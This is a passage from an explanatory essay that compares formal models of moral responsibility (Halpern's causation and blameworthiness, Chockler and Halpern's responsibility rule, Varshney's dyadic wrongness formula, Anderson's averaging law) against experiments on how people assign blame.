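Suzy's stone hits = Suzy throws

Billy's stone hits = Billy throws × (1 − Suzy's stone hits)

bottle shatters = max(Suzy's stone hits, Billy's stone hits)

With "Billy throws" set to 0, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, so she is a cause. With "Suzy throws" set to 0, whether the bottle shatters depends on whether Billy throws. But his stone never actually hit the bottle, and restoring "Billy's stone hits" to its actual value of 0 leaves the bottle whole even when he throws, so he fails the second condition.

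A model that recorded only who threw a stone and whether the bottle broke would count both children as causes, so a program that read the story would also have to extract which stone hit the bottle. In the driver's case, the phone and the brakes enter the equation in the same way, and both count as causes.

The equations can't settle every case. Suppose an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The equations for this case have the same form as those for a fire that either lightning or a match could have started, so the antidote counts as a cause of the drinker's survival. To fix this, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and forbids imagined changes that lead to a less normal situation than the real one. Poisoning is abnormal, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. The ranking can also pick out the doctor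 whose job it was to treat a patient from among a hundred who failed to do so.

Halpern admits that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by choosing a convenient ranking of what is normal. Moral norms also help to determine what is normal. If people judge causality this way, the H in Varshney's formula already contains a moral judgement, even though it is supposed to help explain such judgements.

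### How much difference the act made

Actual causation is all or nothing. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a *degree of blameworthiness* between 0 and 1. It starts from how much more likely the bad outcome is under the act a than under an alternative a′:

δ = max(0, Pr(outcome given do(a)) − Pr(outcome given do(a′)))

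In one example, six people die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If the agent pulls it, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with probability 0.2.

| Outcome | Probability if the agent does nothing | Probability if the agent pulls the lever | δ for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first five die | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sixth dies | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Before costs, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth, because the better option available would have helped only the sixth person.

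The definition then makes an allowance for what the alternative would have cost:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of a′)/N

The extra cost is how much more a′ would cost than a, or 0 if it would cost no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any option. If pulling the lever has an extra cost of 2 and N is 10, blameworthiness for the sixth death falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If N is 100, it falls only to 0.784. When there are several alternatives, the modeller uses the one that gives the highest blameworthiness. The allowance matters most when the alternative requires a great sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but Bob's blameworthiness is close to 0 if N is just above the cost of dying. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that the size of the allowance is somewhat subjective.

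The modeller can use either the agent's own probabilities or those the agent ought to have had. The second option suits a drunk driver who sincerely thinks an accident unlikely, or a lazy doctor who has not read the warnings about a drug. Both kinds of probability describe the situation before the act. If a glance at a phone raises the chance of hitting a cyclist from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the driver's blameworthiness is 0.009, whether or not he hits anyone. The definition therefore treats Hal and Peter alike if they took the same risk, although Cushman found that outcomes affect blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat actual causation as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility, which a modeller can use to account for the outcome.

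Their definitions handle the chairman's case better. If he had rejected the programme, the environment would have been safe, so his blameworthiness is 1 before costs are considered, even though he didn't intend the harm. For good outcomes, they define *praiseworthiness* differently and set it to 0 for anything the agent did not intend. The chairman therefore gets no praise for helping the environment. Knobe's participants showed the same asymmetry, although they gave him a little praise. However, if lost profits count as a cost, the chairman's greed partly excuses him.

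*Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) shows how a program could learn the required probabilities from records of past decisions. The program can also learn the utilities, assuming that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its expected utility. This could build bad habits into the definition. If most drivers in the records glance at their phones, the program will assign a lower utility to leaving the phone alone and reduce the blame for glancing at it.

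### The dyadic test

Varshney calls his counterfactual test *moral appraisal* and words it as "If do(A=0), would I still feel outrage?" He explains that the question is whether the harm would have happened anyway.

The two questions always get opposite answers in his equations, because setting A to 0 removes the wrongness but not the harm. A program that tested for the harm would therefore classify every murder as a tragedy.

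Adding the missing arrow from A to H lets the answer vary, but Varshney's model still relies on the but-for test. Suppose two people independently shoot a man, and either bullet would have killed him. If the first killer had meant no harm, the man would still have died, and the same is true of the second. Under the test, each case therefore counts as a tragedy, and the observer blames the system or fate. As with the but-for test generally, the repair is to let the modeller suppose that one killer was absent while judging the other.

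### Two ways to share responsibility

A group can cause a disaster that none of its members could have prevented. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a fishing fleet that destroys its own fish stocks. If each fisherman has good reason to believe that the others will overfish, his own restraint would hardly change the odds, so his blameworthiness is close to 0. Treated as one agent, the fleet has a blameworthiness close to 1. To divide the fleet's blame among the fishermen, they point to a rule by Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, which first appeared in 2004:

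degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of changes needed before one person's act becomes decisive. Someone who did not cause the outcome gets 0.

Varshney's rule comes from his *node collapse* operator. The dyadic template has room for only one agent, so he claims that observers merge a group into a single agent and then divide its intentionality by the number of members:

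A_individual = A_group/n

With A_group set to 1, the two rules give:

| Case | k | 1/(k + 1) | A_group/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 11 voters in an 11 to 0 win | 5 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Each of the 6 winning voters in a 6 to 5 win | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Each of three marksmen who all fire fatal shots | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each of four players who must all succeed, and do | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In the 11 to 0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter could change the result. In the 6 to 5 vote, any one of the winning voters could have changed it alone. The rules agree about the marksmen because any one shot would have been enough. They differ most when every member's contribution was needed, because the result of dividing by n doesn't depend on how many were.

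Chockler and Halpern's shares of responsibility also don't have to add up to 1. Each of the six winning voters is fully responsible, much as courts don't shorten a murder sentence just because several people took part.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) uses a real siege in London as an example. Police marksmen shot a drunk and suicidal barrister after he aimed a shotgun at them, and each of his three wounds would have killed him. Under Chockler and Halpern's rule, the barrister has a responsibility of 1 for his own death, because nobody would have fired if he had not aimed. An inquest found that the police had fired lawfully, so blame depends on more than causal responsibility.

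Chockler and Halpern define blame as an agent's expected responsibility, given what the agent knows. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the man with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A_group/n is also 1/10, but it doesn't depend on what the men know. If one man learns that his rifle has the bullet, his degree of blame rises to 1 and A_group/n doesn't change.

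Varshney's rule is also strange when applied to intention. If eleven people stab a man, each may want him dead as much as a lone killer would. Yet dividing A by 11 makes each stabbing an eleventh as wrong when α, the exponent in the formula for wrongness, is 1.

Halpern calls the responsibility rule he devised with Chockler naive, and suggests that responsibility might instead halve with each change needed. He also describes an election in which one voter controls 8 votes, a second controls 3, and both back the winner. If voters can't split their votes, the second voter makes no difference and has a responsibility of 0. If they can, the first voter could have split 4 to 4, which would have made the second voter decisive, so the second voter's responsibility is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the second voter controlled one vote and the first controlled 1,000.

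### How people divide responsibility

In *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), 69 people each played ten rounds of a game with three computer-controlled teammates. They had twelve seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram, then saw everyone's errors and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10. Some teams won if their errors added up to 6 or less, others if nobody was off by more than 2, and others if at least one player was exactly right.

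Suppose a team loses if any player's answer is off by more than 2, and its four players are off by 4, 1, 2 and 3. The team would still have lost if only one of the two bad answers had been corrected, so nobody is responsible under the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern's rule gives 5 out of 10 to each of the two players who exceeded the limit. A third rule sets each player's responsibility equal to the size of their error, giving 4, 1, 2 and 3.

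Chockler and Halpern's rule came closest to people's ratings, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. It fit 52 of the 69 participants best, and matching fit the other 17 best. Participants also blamed players more for larger errors that made no difference to the result.

These results don't rule out simple division, because splitting the blame equally between the two players who missed the limit also gives them 5 each. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) designed team tasks that separate the two explanations. The team has four players, here called Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, and wins only if Cal, Dee and at least one of Ann and Ben succeed.

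Suppose a team of four wins only if Cal and Dee both succeed and at least one of Ann and Ben does. The team loses, and Ann is one of three players who failed. Dividing the blame equally gives her a third of it, whether the player who succeeded was Ben or Cal. Participants blamed her more when it was Cal. In that case, only Dee's result has to change before Ann's becomes decisive. If Ben was the one who succeeded, Cal and Dee would both have to succeed and Ben would have to fail, because his success makes Ann's unnecessary.

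Contrary to Chockler and Halpern's rule, when all four players failed, participants blamed Cal and Dee more than Ann and Ben, although each player was two changes away from being decisive. Cal would have been decisive if Dee and either Ann or Ben had succeeded, while Ann would have been decisive only if Cal and Dee had both succeeded. Zultan and colleagues found in three experiments that blame depended on the number of ways a player could have become decisive.

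Bystanders are a bigger problem for the rule. If ten people watch an attack that any one of them could have stopped, each has a responsibility of 1, the same as a lone witness. But people feel less responsible when others could also have helped. Varshney uses this *bystander effect* to support dividing by n, and his rule fits this case better.

Lagnado and colleagues explain the effect by adding *criticality*, which is how important someone's contribution seems before anyone acts. Their simple rule assigns 1 to someone the group cannot do without and divides 1 equally among people who could replace one another. In their experiment, 40 people rated how critical a player was in various team tasks, and the rule's values correlated with these ratings at 0.97.

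Participants then rated how responsible the player was for the result. In one comparison, all four members of a team had failed. Participants held the player more responsible if all four had needed to succeed than if one success would have been enough, although the player alone could have changed the result only in the second case. When the task, and therefore the player's criticality, stayed the same, participants held the player more responsible if the player had been decisive. They seemed to take both criticality and decisiveness into account.

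Division by n therefore seems to be a special case for people who could replace one another, such as ten bystanders on a riverbank, but not an anaesthetist and a surgeon who each walk out of an operation. However, these experiments used games without victims or bad intentions, so they are better evidence about causal responsibility than about wrongness. Even causal responsibility doesn't depend only on making a difference, because people sometimes hold group members responsible when their contributions made no relevant difference, as Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) point out in *Attributing Responsibility*.

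### Many victims

Varshney treats victims in the same way as agents. If a factory poisons a river that thousands of people use, observers merge them into one patient, and each person gets a share of the group's vulnerability:

P_individual = P_group/n

He says that this explains *compassion fade*, in which people feel less outrage as the number of victims rises. Whether it does depends on α. Let W₁ be the wrongness of harming one victim who has the whole of P. If n victims each have P/n, the wrongness of harming each of them is W₁/n^α. Adding up all n gives

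W_total = n × W₁/n^α = n^(1 − α) × W₁

For a hundred victims, the results are:

| α | Wrongness per victim | Total wrongness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 × W₁ | 10 × W₁ |
| 1 | 0.01 × W₁ | W₁ |
| 2 | 0.0001 × W₁ | 0.01 × W₁ |

As the number of victims grows, concern for each victim always falls, but total concern falls only if α is above 1. Varshney's "vigilant" communities have an α above 1, so they would care less about a hundred victims than about one, while his "numb" communities would care more.

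The calculation also relies on his assumption that total vulnerability stays constant, so that a hundred people together are only as vulnerable as one. If each victim kept a full P, the total would be n × W₁, and compassion would not fade. If observers judged the hundred as a single patient, the total would be W₁ regardless of the number of victims.

Varshney also uses dilution to explain the *identifiable victim effect*, in which people care more about one named victim than about thousands in a statistic. That comparison changes both whether victims are named and how many there are. A named child and an unnamed child both have an n of 1, so if people care more about the named child, dilution can't be the reason, and the name would have to raise P.

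He presents both effects as established but cites no experiments on either. To test his explanation, researchers would have to vary names and numbers separately. They would also have to measure concern for the whole group, for example by total donations, because a fall in concern per victim fits any positive α.

### Gangs, boards and chains of command

Varshney claims that people merge a group more readily when it seems cohesive. He uses this to explain why a conspiracy provokes more outrage than a stock market crash. But merging also dilutes responsibility. If observers merge a gang of ten, each member gets a tenth of A_group, while each of ten unconnected strangers keeps a full A. Joining a gang would then make someone seem less responsible, unless A_group rises enough to offset the division. Varshney doesn't say how A_group depends on its members.

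People apply another rule, *agentic reduction*, to companies. They look for one person, usually the chief executive, to stand for the whole organisation. On an eleven-person board, the chief executive would get all of A_group under this rule and an eleventh of it under the other rule. A program would need a way to select the right rule.

Chains of command raise the same problem. Suppose a crime boss orders a gunman to kill a witness. Varshney splits the event into two dyads, in which the boss harms the gunman by manipulating him and the gunman harms the witness, and adds them:

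W_total = W₁ + W₂

The subscripts number the dyads. If the gunman is a willing professional, the boss has not harmed him, so W₁ is 0. All the wrongness then comes from the gunman's dyad, and the boss has done nothing wrong.

Varshney adds that people often simplify the chain by treating the gunman as a tool, which leaves one dyad with the boss as agent and the witness as patient. In this simplified version, the gunman has done nothing wrong. Chockler and Halpern's rule instead gives the boss and the gunman a responsibility of 1 each, assuming that the witness would have lived if either had refused.

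Typecasting might explain when people overlook the middleman. A conscript who shoots because an officer is threatening to kill him looks like a victim, which should lower his perceived intentionality, while a professional killer doesn't, so people should still see him as an agent. Varshney's shortcut treats the conscript and the professional killer alike.

Some evidence suggests that people judge middlemen less harshly. In an experiment in *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants held a company that made the decisions about a faulty oil rig more responsible than the company that installed it. A second experiment and its replication found an asymmetry between blame for bad side effects and praise for good ones, but only for those who made decisions, not for those who carried them out. The researchers take this as a sign that people judged those who carried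 out decisions in less moral terms. These results support giving middlemen a smaller share of responsibility, but don't show that people ignore them.

The law sometimes blames the last person in a chain instead. In an example Halpern discusses, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. If Bob was merely careless, Anne's spill is a cause of the fire. If he acted maliciously, the law does not count it as a cause. Unlike the crime boss, Anne did not want anyone to do harm, so a rule for chains has to account for the first person's intent as well as the order of events. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) notes that researchers know less about blame when harmful behaviour spreads from person to person without orders.

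*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) considers a nuclear strike that requires a president to authorise it and two officers to turn their keys. If all three go ahead, any one of them could have prevented it, so Chockler and Halpern's rule gives each a responsibility of 1. Varshney's shortcut would leave only the president responsible.

Suppose instead that the president authorises the strike and one officer refuses. The paper counts people as responsible for an outcome only if they had a strategy that would have prevented it. Nobody alone could have guaranteed a strike, so nobody is responsible for the absence of one. The paper calls this a *responsibility gap*. Chockler and Halpern's rule takes the other officer's choice as given. If the officer who refused had agreed, the missiles would have been launched, so that officer is fully responsible for preventing the strike.

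## Adding, averaging or multiplying intent and harm

Two observers can agree on what a driver meant to do and how badly he hurt a cyclist, yet judge him differently because they combine the two facts differently. Varshney's formula, W = k(A × P × H)^α, multiplies them. The psychologist Norman Anderson and his colleagues tested which integration rule people use and concluded that people usually average intent and damage.

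### The blame law

Anderson's approach, *information integration theory*, divides a judgement into three steps. In *valuation*, the observer gives each piece of information a private value, so that "he did it on purpose" might become 16 out of 20. In *integration*, the observer combines these values into one. In *response*, the observer expresses the result as something others can see, such as a rating or a punishment. An experimenter controls the story and records the response, but has to infer the valuation and integration.

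For blame, the proposed rule is a weighted average of how responsible the person was and how bad the consequences were:

blame = (w_R × R + w_C × C)/(w_R + w_C)

R and C are the values of responsibility and consequences, meaning how bad each one is, and the two w's are their weights, meaning how much each one counts. Anderson and his colleagues often write the rule with a plus sign, as in "Punishment = Intent + Damage", but they mean an average.

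The difference between adding and averaging matters when one of the facts is mild. Suppose a driver swerves at a cyclist on purpose and breaks her mirror, and an observer gives the intent a value of 16 and the damage a value of 4. If the observer had heard only about the intent, the driver's blame would be 16. Learning about the mirror raises it to 20 under addition but lowers it to 10 under averaging with equal weights.

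### Parallel lines and fans

To see how an experimenter can tell the rules apart, suppose that intent and harm each have a value of either 0.2 or 0.8:

| Intent | Harm | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

More harm raises the average by 0.3 whether intent is low or high, but it raises the product by 0.12 when intent is low and by 0.48 when intent is high. On a graph with harm on the horizontal axis and a separate line for each level of intent, the averages therefore form parallel lines and the products form lines that fan out. Sums also form parallel lines, so parallel lines are evidence against multiplying but don't show whether people add or average.

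The psychologist Manuel Leon used this method with children and adults. He combined three levels of intent with four levels of damage, and the lines were nearly parallel. Hommers and Anderson, in *Moral Algebra of Harm and Recompense*, list his studies among several that support the averaging rule.

About a fifth of the children ignored the damage if it was accidental, and otherwise took both damage and intent into account. Graphs of group averages can hide a minority like this. Suppose more damage adds 5 points to a punishment, except that a fifth of the children add nothing when the act was an accident. The group's average then rises by 4 points for accidents and 5 points for other acts. The lines on the graph fan out slightly, although none of the children multiplied anything. Hommers and Anderson recommend *personal design*, in which an experimenter builds the experiment around one person's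 values and experience.

### Ruined stamps

Hommers and Anderson tested whether the rule still held when the offender made up for the damage, in four experiments with a total of 58 students at the University of California, San Diego. Each student imagined being a stamp collector whose stamps another collector had ruined, and said how much the offender should be punished.

The stories varied the offender's *culpa*, the damage and the recompense. *Culpa* is Hommers and Anderson's term for a scale of fault that includes carelessness as well as intent. The offender either failed to notice his glass of Kool-Aid while carefully handing over a stamp with tweezers, knocked over an open inkpot after a warning, or poured ink on a stamp in a rage because the owner wouldn't swap it. The damage was 2 or 10 stamps in some experiments and 2 or 16 in others. As recompense, the offender replaced none, half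 or all of the ruined stamps.

In the first experiment, the lines for damage and culpa were parallel, whether or not the story mentioned recompense. The lines involving recompense formed fans, because replacing the stamps reduced the punishment more for a deliberate act than for an accident, and more when the damage was greater.

A fan suggests multiplication, in which replacing all the stamps would cut any punishment by the same percentage, but averaging can also produce a fan if some facts have more weight than others. In this invented example, culpa has a weight of 2. Replacing nothing has a value of 16 and a weight of 1, while replacing everything has a value of 2 and a weight of 3.

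| Recompense | Accident (value 4) | Carelessness (value 10) | Deliberate act (value 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Full | 2.8 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Punishment rises by 8 points across the first row but by only 4.8 across the second. Full recompense leaves less of the total weight for culpa, so differences in culpa change the punishment less.

Hommers and Anderson found that when the story included culpa as well as damage and recompense, the lines for recompense became flatter and five of their six points moved up. Multiplying every point on a line by the same number can't produce both changes, because a number below 1 would flatten the line but lower it, and a number above 1 would raise the line but make it steeper. Averaging can explain both, because the extra information reduces the weight of recompense, which flattens the line, and a middling value for culpa pulls low ratings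 up.

### The crossover test

The second experiment, with ten students, added stories that gave only one piece of information. Suppose someone who hears only about culpa assigns punishments of 4 for an accident, 10 for carelessness and 16 for a deliberate act, then learns that two stamps were ruined, which has a value of 10. Averaging the two with equal weights changes the punishments to 7, 10 and 13. The punishment rises for the accident but falls for the deliberate act, so on a graph the new line crosses the old one. If the person instead added something for the two stamps, every punishment would rise.

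The lines in the experiment did cross. Multiplication would also require the lines involving recompense to meet at a single point, and they did not. Lane and Anderson had earlier compared averaging with adding as models of judgements that combine intention and outcome, and averaging did better there too.

This test can fail if people guess what the story left out, as participants in Leon's studies seemed to do. If they always assumed the same amount of damage, mentioning the damage would replace one fixed value with another, and the lines wouldn't cross. Hommers and Anderson therefore take the crossing as a sign that their students made little use of such guesses. The students even seemed to judge recompense by itself, although replacing a stamp implies that it was ruined.

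A guess that depends on culpa could have the opposite effect. People might add intent and harm but assume, when they aren't told the damage, that a clumsy collector ruined one stamp and a furious one ruined ten. Learning that the number was two would then raise the punishment for the accident and lower it for the deliberate act, so the lines would cross without any averaging. Such guesses are plausible, since observers also fill in missing victims and culprits. Experimenters could check this by asking participants how many stamps they pictured.

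### Why replacing the stamps mattered so much

Whether the offender replaced the stamps had several times as much effect on the punishment the students chose as whether he had ruined two or ten. Hommers and Anderson call this large effect of recompense paradoxical, since the replacements were worth no more than the stamps he had ruined.

Subtracting the replaced stamps from the ruined ones doesn't easily explain the result. The net loss would be 2, 1 or 0 stamps when he ruined two, and 10, 5 or 0 when he ruined ten, depending on whether he replaced none, half or all of them. On average, ruining ten instead of two would add 4 stamps to the loss and replacing all instead of none would remove 6, so recompense should have had only one and a half times the effect of damage. The gap could be larger if students saw ten ruined stamps as hardly worse than two, but then replacing half of the ten should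 have made little difference.

Hommers and Anderson report that the paradox is stronger at younger ages, and suggest that it may have a biological basis in reactions of submission and acceptance. This is speculative, because younger children also differ from adults in what they have learned about apologies and property. Hommers and Anderson also report that the averaging rule holds for children as young as four, although the values people put into it change as they grow up.

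The dyadic formula has no variable for recompense. If a modeller subtracts recompense from H, an offender who replaces everything gets a wrongness of zero, however malicious he was. It may be better to leave recompense out of W, because the students were deciding on a punishment, and someone can deserve a milder punishment for an equally wrong act.

### Can the rating scale be trusted?

A graph of ratings shows the result of integration only if people turn their private judgements into ratings evenly. Suppose observers multiply, as in the table of averages and products, but report the logarithm of the result. Logarithms turn products into sums:

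log(A × H) = log A + log H

The base-10 logarithms of the four products are −1.40, −0.80, −0.80 and −0.19. More harm now adds about 0.60 at both levels of intent, so the fan becomes two parallel lines. Conversely, if observers average intent and harm but exaggerate high values in their ratings, the parallel lines can become a fan.

Anderson replies that the rule and the scale have to be tested together, a method he calls *functional measurement*. In *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, Anderson (1977) argues that valid psychological scales depend on empirically valid laws. If people average with fixed weights and use the rating scale evenly, the lines must be parallel. If either assumption is false, the lines usually won't be parallel, though they can be if both are false and the errors cancel out. Parallel lines therefore support both assumptions.

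The logarithm shows how errors can cancel, so the reply needs more than one parallel graph. Hommers and Anderson took care to make the ratings even. Their 20-point scale had an example at each end more extreme than the stories in the main design. At the top, a jealous collector destroyed a dozen or more stamps and replaced none. At the bottom, the owner spilt the drink on one of his own stamps, and the other collector gave him a new one anyway. Students saw each example four times and did six practice trials. The examples and practice were meant to keep students from running out of scale, which would squeeze the highest ratings together.

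The results for damage, culpa and recompense all came from the same people using the same scale, so taking logarithms of one means taking logarithms of all three. That could make the fans for recompense more nearly parallel, but the parallel lines for damage and culpa would no longer be parallel. The experiments are too small to settle this. Damage had little effect, so its two lines were close together, and even a proportional fan between them would have been hard to see. In the second experiment, the lines for recompense and culpa looked like a fan, but the fan wasn't statistically significant. With ten students, failing to find a fan is weak evidence that the lines are parallel.

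The crossover test depends much less on the scale. Taking logarithms, or rescaling in any other way that preserves the order of judgements, can't change whether new information raises or lowers a rating. If learning about two ruined stamps raises one punishment and lowers another, simple addition is wrong, even if nobody knows how far apart the points on the scale are. People may still have guessed the missing damage, and better measurement of punishment wouldn't resolve whether they did.

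### The murder that fails

The rules differ most on failed attempts, but none of the main stamp stories had an offender who tried to ruin a stamp and failed. If a gunman fires at a woman and misses, and she never notices, H is 0, so the dyadic formula gives a W of 0 for any k and any positive α. Yet Varshney himself says that people judge failed murder severely, and Kupfer and colleagues report that people judge a failed attempt to be just as wrong as a successful one.

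Rating everything from 1 to 7 hides the problem, because that scale has no zero. The failed murder might then get 7 for intention, 7 for vulnerability and 1 for harm, for a product of 49. But a blameless accident that kills someone would get 1, 7 and 7, which also makes 49. If a and h are the same ratings on a scale that starts from 0, the product on the new scale contains

(1 + a) × (1 + h) = 1 + a + h + (a × h)

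so changing the scale has added separate terms for intention and harm to a rule that was supposed to only multiply.

One repair is to replace actual harm with expected harm. If the gunman had a 0.9 chance of killing her, H is 0.9 whether he hits or misses, and the failed murder comes out just as wrong as the successful one. The probability has to be the agent's own estimate, because a poisoner who mistakes sugar for arsenic has no real chance of killing anyone but believes he does. Two of the formula's three inputs would then describe the agent's mind, and the suffering that the observer sees would no longer equal P × H. The outcome would also no longer affect the result, which suits judgements of wrongness much better than judgements of blame or punishment.

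Another repair adds a separate term for intention. If the term is just a multiple of A, the man who smashes a rock is in the wrong again. Multiplying the term by P avoids this, because a rock has no vulnerability. People also give some blame for accidents, which requires another term for harm without intention. That term must not blame falling branches, so the modeller has to separate an agent's general capacity to plan from what the agent did on this occasion. With culpa for the agent's fault on this occasion, these changes give

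judgement = capacity × P × (b × culpa + c × H)

where b and c are weights that add up to 1. Culpa is more useful here than intention because it can give a driver who glances at a phone a score between that of a careful driver and that of a malicious one.

### Different weights for wrongness and blame

Cushman's 2008 results offer a rough way to choose the weights. Each of his factors was present in half the stories, so the share of variation that it explained is proportional to the square of its effect on the ratings. Taking square roots and scaling them to add up to 1 gives these approximate weights:

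| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Harm | Predicted score for a failed murder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Blame | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Punishment | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the three factors add up, on a scale from 0 for a story with none of them to 1 for a story with all three. A failed murder, which has belief and desire but no harm, scores nearly as high on wrongness as a successful one but almost a third lower on blame.

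Treating belief and desire together as culpa gives b and c values of roughly 0.9 and 0.1 for wrongness, and 0.7 and 0.3 for blame. With every other input set to 0 or 1, the repaired formula produces the following:

| Case | Original product (α = 1, k = 1) | Repaired, for wrongness | Repaired, for blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed murder | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Blameless fatal accident | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
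| Deliberately smashed rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person killed by a falling branch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repaired formula fits these cases because it has more parameters, so a modeller would need new cases to test it. It also can't explain why Cushman's participants blamed a would-be attacker less when something else hurt the victim, because the attacker's H is 0 whether or not the victim is hurt.

The split between wrongness and blame also limits how well the stamp experiments can test Varshney's formula. Hommers and Anderson asked about punishment, whereas his W stands for wrongness. People could average culpa and damage to decide on a punishment and still largely ignore the damage when deciding how wrong the act was.

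Kupfer and colleagues use the same split to criticise theories like Alicke's, in which an emotional reaction to the outcome makes intentions look worse. Such theories can't easily explain why the outcome affects blame and punishment but not wrongness, because worse intentions ought to raise all three. Kupfer and colleagues also describe an alternative that Cushman developed with Martin. In their account, one mental process responds to the agent's beliefs and intentions, and determines wrongness. Blame and punishment also depend on a second process, which responds to who caused the harm. A formal model of this would need at least two equations that share the agent's beliefs and intentions as an input.

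### When the weights change

Distracted people can recognise an accident and still judge it more harshly than usual. Anderson's separation of weights from values helps to describe this, since the value of the innocent intention stays the same while its weight falls. Kupfer and colleagues also report that distraction doesn't affect judgements of attempted harm, which is hard to explain with a simple integration rule.

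Suppose intention normally has a weight of 3, harm has a weight of 1, and distraction lowers the weight of intention to 1.5. An accident has an intention of 0 and a harm of 1, while a failed attempt has an intention of 1 and a harm of 0.

| Rule | Accident, normally | Accident, distracted | Attempt, normally | Attempt, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Averaging | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
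| Averaging, with only innocent intentions losing weight | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Adding gets both results wrong, because it predicts that the accident will look just as bad and the attempt less bad. Ordinary averaging gets the accident right but not the attempt. Only the last rule reproduces both results. A pure product also fails, because it gives zero for every accident and every failed attempt, with or without distraction.

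Psychology offers a reason to think that innocent intentions are special. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that forgiving an accident takes effort because an observer has to override an initial reaction to the harm. An attempt that hurts nobody involves no such conflict. They also describe an American study of strong partisans, in which learning that a violation was accidental, or intentional for a good reason, reduced blame less when the offender supported the opposing party. How much an excuse reduces blame seems to depend on who offers it and on how much attention the observer can spare.

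The weights also change with age. According to Kupfer and colleagues, three-year-olds often blame people equally for accidental and intentional harm. By four or five, children are less likely to call accidents naughty, but they continue to base punishment on outcomes until about seven. Between about 60 and 90, people again condemn accidents more and see more negligence in them. Young children may likewise think people should take more care, since they judge accidents more harshly when the person was careless.

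This is compatible with Hommers and Anderson's claim that the averaging rule stays the same from the age of four. The claim is weaker than it sounds because an average with a zero weight for intention describes a child who looks only at the damage. With a higher weight for intention, the same rule describes an adult who looks mostly at intention. To show that the rule is constant, experimenters need evidence such as crossing lines at each age, as well as ratings that some set of weights can fit.

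### A fitted model with sums and products

A moral model can both add and multiply. The sociologist David Heise's *affect control theory* does both to predict how an event changes people's impressions of those involved. It describes an event as an actor, a behaviour and an object, which is the person acted on. In "the driver threatens the cyclist", the driver is the actor and the cyclist is the object.

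Researchers first ask people to rate each actor, behaviour and object separately. The ratings run from about −4 to +4 on three dimensions: how good or bad something seems, how powerful or weak, and how lively or quiet. Other people then rate the driver and the cyclist again after reading the whole event. Statistical regression finds the equations that best predict the second set of ratings from the first. For how good the actor now seems, a simplified equation is

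new actor = c₀ + (c₁ × actor) + (c₂ × behaviour) + (c₃ × object) + (c₄ × behaviour × object)

The full equations also include power and liveliness, and further products. The product of behaviour and object lets the same act create different impressions depending on who receives it. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are 0.4, c₄ is 0.1, and the other two constants are 0. These numbers are invented for illustration. An actor with a starting rating of +1 then ends up with these ratings:

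| Behaviour | Object is a child (+3) | Object is a torturer (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Helps (+3) | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Hurts (−3) | −1.7 | 0.1 |

If the equation contained only the product, hurting a torturer would look as good as helping a child, because −3 × −3 and 3 × 3 are both 9. The separate term for the behaviour prevents this by lowering the actor's rating for any harmful act. Unlike Varshney's power law, the equation covers help as well as harm.

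Including separate terms makes such an equation less sensitive to the position of zero. If someone adds 1 to every rating of behaviours and objects, the product expands into the old product plus separate terms for the behaviour and the object. The regression can absorb those terms by changing c₀, c₂ and c₃, so its predictions stay the same. A formula that only multiplies can't absorb them because it has no separate terms to adjust. Including separate terms doesn't solve the problem with logarithms, which change the spacing between the ratings as well as the position of zero.

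Affect control theory avoids the zero for failed murder in a different way. It treats "murders" and "tries to murder" as separate behaviours, and people can rate both as very bad. But each rating combines what the actor intended with what happened, so the equations can't show how much either contributed. They also predict how good or bad the actor seems, which is closer to blame or a judgement of character than to the wrongness of the act. Calculating the rating of "tries to murder", instead of asking people for it, would still require a rule for combining intent and harm.

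## Deriving permissibility from rules

A wrongness score doesn't determine whether an act is permissible. A modeller could forbid any act that scores above 0.5, but that cut-off alone would not account for the best-known pair of trolley cases. Most people would let a bystander turn a train away from five men and towards one, but most would not let the same bystander throw a man off a footbridge to stop the train, although both acts kill one person and save five.

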